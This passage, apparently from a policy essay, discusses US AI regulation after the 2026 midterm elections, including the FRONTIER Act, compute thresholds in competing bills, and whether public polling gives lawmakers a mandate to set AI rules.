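Congress did much less than the states. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) describes a weak measure on electricity costs as the only step Congress could plausibly take just before the midterms. By then, three years of national polls had shown large majorities for stricter rules.

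Lawmakers moved fastest after the election. Trahan published the new outline of the FRONTIER Act within sixteen days of the vote, and Politico reported that she might advance the bill without its Republican co-author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation that month. This suggests that public opinion affects policy mainly by changing who holds power, and less by persuading those who already have it. But Democrats won for many reasons, and Trahan could have rewritten the bill in the same way if they had won entirely on the economy.

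### Do the polls give legislators a mandate?

Lau and colleagues say that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI. They cite the NBC exit poll, in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Other coverage of that poll mentions only data centres, so the poll may be evidence of a mandate on where companies build them rather than on AI.

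A better case for a mandate is that many surveys agree. Majorities in both parties have favoured stricter rules for years, in probability samples as well as opt-in ones, and the joint California poll showed that a majority can hold even when a critic helps write the questions. People also have a moral claim to a say in whether companies may take risks with a technology that might kill them or take their jobs, even if they can't explain how it works. Companies have lobbyists and campaign money, while most people can make themselves heard only through votes and surveys.

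The opposing case is that polls are a poor way to choose the details of a law, and that the details largely determine what an AI law does. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause systems above 10²⁵ operations, while the FRONTIER Act and Utah's bill begin at 10²⁶, ten times higher. Hardly any voter could say which threshold is better, so a poll on the question would collect guesses. The right number may also change as developers learn to build more capable systems with less computing power. Many people accept that they lack this knowledge. In the Annenberg survey, a third weren't sure even which level of government should lead, and in Gallup's survey, far more people wanted independent experts to test AI than wanted the government to do it.

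Another objection is that supporters who agree in polls may not agree on a single bill. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubts that AI sceptics can form a broad coalition. Some want to protect jobs or the environment, others want to prevent extinction, and one law may not satisfy both groups.

One compromise is to let the public choose the aims and experts choose the methods. This works well for much of AI policy. Voters can say that companies, not the public, should have to show that a system is safe, while engineers design the tests. But the compromise fails when somebody has to decide how much danger is acceptable. Engineers might estimate that a system has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, but their expertise would not be enough to decide whether to release it. Voters could reasonably insist on making that judgement themselves.
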